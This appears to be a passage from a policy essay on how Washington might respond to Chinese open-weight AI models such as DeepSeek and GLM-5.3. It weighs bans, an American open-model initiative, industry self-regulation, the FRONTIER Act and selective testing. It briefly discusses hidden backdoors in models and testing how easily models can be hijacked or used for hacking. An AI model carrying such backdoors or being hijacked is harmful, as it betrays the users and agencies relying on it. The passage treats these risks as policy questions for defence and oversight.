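Uren's favorite recommendation is a national initiative to build American open-weight models. The committees want it to combine public computing power, shared testing facilities, and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, Mint reports. They found that American companies lacked a domestic open-weight model competitive on price and performance. A ban without a replacement would leave those companies paying much more or ignoring the spirit of the ban where they could.

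An American model would help a lot with backdoors, because an American agency could ask to see its training records. It would not help with misuse, because hackers could download it too. The government could reduce that danger by testing the model's hacking ability before release, but the August exemption seems to have removed this step for open-weight models.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, supports American open models and opposes regulation that would require such tests. He told the Las Vegas conference in August that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials had finished it. The 48-hour figure is an exaggeration, but GLM-5.3 appeared ten days after the August 4 meeting and changed what open-weight models could do. A rule that required testing once a model reached a certain level of ability would have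 lasted longer than one that listed dangerous models by name, which would have been out of date immediately.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a middle course, an independent body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the securities industry's own regulator of American brokers. AI companies would have a large say in its safety reviews. Such a body could work for OpenAI or Google, but it would have less hold over a foreign developer that only publishes a model file. Brokers obey FINRA because they need its approval to do business, and such a developer wouldn't.

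In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act on November 19, which she introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The act would set minimum federal safeguards for powerful models and generally let states keep laws that are at least as protective. Like Bessent's body, it would constrain American developers much more than Chinese ones.

### Whose interests do restrictions serve?

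David Sacks says the biggest closed-model companies want the government to remove their open-source competition. His charge is easy to believe, because Chinese models can cost a small fraction of what American ones do, and every customer who can't use them is a possible customer for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Even a well-intentioned safety rule that applied equally to all developers could favour the closed companies. Suppose the law required every developer to show that its model won't help criminals break into networks. A closed developer whose model failed could add filters, vet its customers and try again. An open developer can't rely on those safeguards after release, so it might have to keep the weights private.

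But a proposal can benefit closed companies without their being behind it, and the danger can still be real. The DeepSeek order came from a council of government agencies. Amodei has argued against banning Chinese models. Under the House committees' initiative, closed companies would help train open competitors, and it would be odd for them to lobby for that. Sacks's warning is a good reason to check companies' claims about rival models against tests by CAISI and other governments. In GLM-5.3's case, the results largely matched Anthropic's claims.

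China's foreign ministry said that Washington was overstretching the idea of national security, and its commerce ministry called the DeepSeek order discriminatory and demanded that the United States revoke it, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). In a fuller statement, reported in the state newspaper Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems*, the ministry cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity and personal information as proof that China protects data.

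The complaint about discrimination is partly fair. CyberScoop notes that some of Mullin's concerns about privacy and data collection could apply to American AI models too. The reference to Chinese law is less convincing, because DHS fears that the Chinese state itself will demand the data, and a law that makes companies careful with personal information would not necessarily prevent that. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries also blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025.

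Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, made a more practical objection in Global Times' *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*. Ma said the order would raise costs for agencies and their contractors. Ma also said Washington can block the models inside the government but can't contain their wider use, because anyone can run them independently. That second point is true, and it applies to hackers as much as to businesses.

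### Testing and restricting selectively

Washington could adopt a more selective policy instead of imposing a general ban or doing nothing. Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. Ro Khanna similarly wants a federal agency to test every model, wherever it comes from.

Each part of such a policy would address a different worry. Tests can measure how well a model hacks and how easily strangers can hijack it, and CAISI already publishes results of both kinds, but tests are much worse at finding backdoors. Standards could require suppliers to ship signed files in safe formats and to disclose which model a product is built on, which would make it possible to enforce a ban like the one on DeepSeek. Restrictions could apply only where an undetected backdoor would do the most damage,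 such as in writing code for weapons or controlling a power grid, and not to uses like a restaurant's chatbot.

None of that would take a model away from a criminal. NTIA described one way to try, which is to make websites that distribute models remove restricted weights, but noted that Mistral had released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single company controls. Regulating access to hardware may be more promising, because large models usually run in commercial data centres. The government could require American cloud companies to check who is renting enough processors to run a model like GLM-5.3 and to act on signs of an attack. A hacker could still rent from a company in another country, as the attackers who left their files on servers in Hong Kong apparently did.
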